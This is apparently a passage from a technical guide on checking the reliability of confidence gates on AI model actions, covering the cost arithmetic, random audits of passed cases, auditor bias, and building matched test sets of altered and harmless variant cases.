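The cost rule shows why confidence is of little use for the most serious actions. If a wrong action costs 10,000 and a review costs 5, letting the model act alone is worthwhile only if it is right at least 99.95% of the time. To be 95% sure that a gate was this reliable, an operator would need to check about 6,000 cases the gate passed and find no errors. Reviewing every such action may be simpler if there are few of them and the reviewer can spot the error.

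For everything else, random audits can reveal errors that no score detects. In the earlier mixture example, 45 of the 890 passed cases were confident errors on altered inputs. If a reviewer checks 58 passed cases at random, the chance of seeing at least one of these errors is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{45}{890}\right)^{58} \approx 0.95.$$

The checks cost 5 each, or 290 in total, compared with 6,650 for the gate's errors and reviews together. The number of checks needed is about 3 divided by the error rate, so rarer errors require more. If only nine of the 890 cases were such errors, the auditor would need 295 checks.

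Finding an error is much easier than measuring how common errors are. An auditor who made 58 checks would find about four errors, including those on ordinary cases. If the auditor found exactly four, the estimated error rate would be 7%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 16%.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If the familiar answer fooled the auditor half the time, a 95% chance of catching at least one error would take 117 checks. Wrong suggestions strongly influenced the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, so auditors should answer the case themselves before they see the model's answer.

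Even an imperfect method for finding familiar-looking cases can reduce the number of checks an audit needs. Suppose a text search picked out 150 of the passed cases, including all 45 errors. Nine random checks within that group would give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. In practice, some checks should still come from the remaining cases, because the search may have missed errors.

Audits find errors only after the system has acted, so they suit actions that can be reversed. They also produce marked cases from real traffic, which the operator can use to adjust thresholds. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* trains a separate model on recent marked cases to predict where the deployed model will fail. The separate model can help with altered inputs only if the marked cases include some.

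### Building a matched test set

Random audits may take a long time to collect enough altered cases, so an evaluator should also write some. The evaluator can sample routine cases from the system's own records in which one identifiable detail decides the right action, then write an altered version and a harmless variant of each. For the shop with a 30-day returns policy, the original could be a purchase made 29 days ago, the altered version one made 31 days ago, and the harmless variant one made 28 days ago. The harmless variant shows whether the gate responds to any change or only to changes that affect the right action.

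Chen and colleagues' medical pairs show how to do this on a large scale. The replacement findings came from a medical knowledge base, so the language model rewriting the case did not have to invent symptoms. A pair stayed in the set only if at least two of three model judges agreed that the altered case supported the new diagnosis. This filter would remove a pair if two judges wrongly favored the old diagnosis, so the pairs most likely to fool models may be missing. An evaluator with a smaller set can avoid this by having two people work out each answer independently, without seeing any model's reply, and dropping cases on which they can't agree.

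The test has to run through the complete system, including its production prompt, tools and current threshold, because a short test prompt can be misleading, as Jo's results show. For each version, the evaluator should record the answer, the confidence and whether the gate passed it, then report coverage and the error rate among passed cases separately for originals, harmless variants and altered cases. The evaluator should also count the pairs where the gate passed the same answer to both the original and the altered case, since these are the errors we would expect familiarity to cause.

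If the gate passes 90% of altered cases and half of those are wrong, about 110 altered cases are enough to estimate the error rate to within 10 percentage points. Each should come from a different original, because several changes to one case tend to succeed or fail together. An evaluator who adjusts the threshold needs a second set of about the same size to test the new setting.

A third of this test set is altered cases, probably far more than in real traffic, so its overall error rate is a poor estimate of the deployed gate's. The evaluator should weight the results by how common each kind of case is in real traffic, as estimated from the random audits. The cases should stay private so they don't end up in training data, and the operator should repeat the test whenever the model or its prompt changes.
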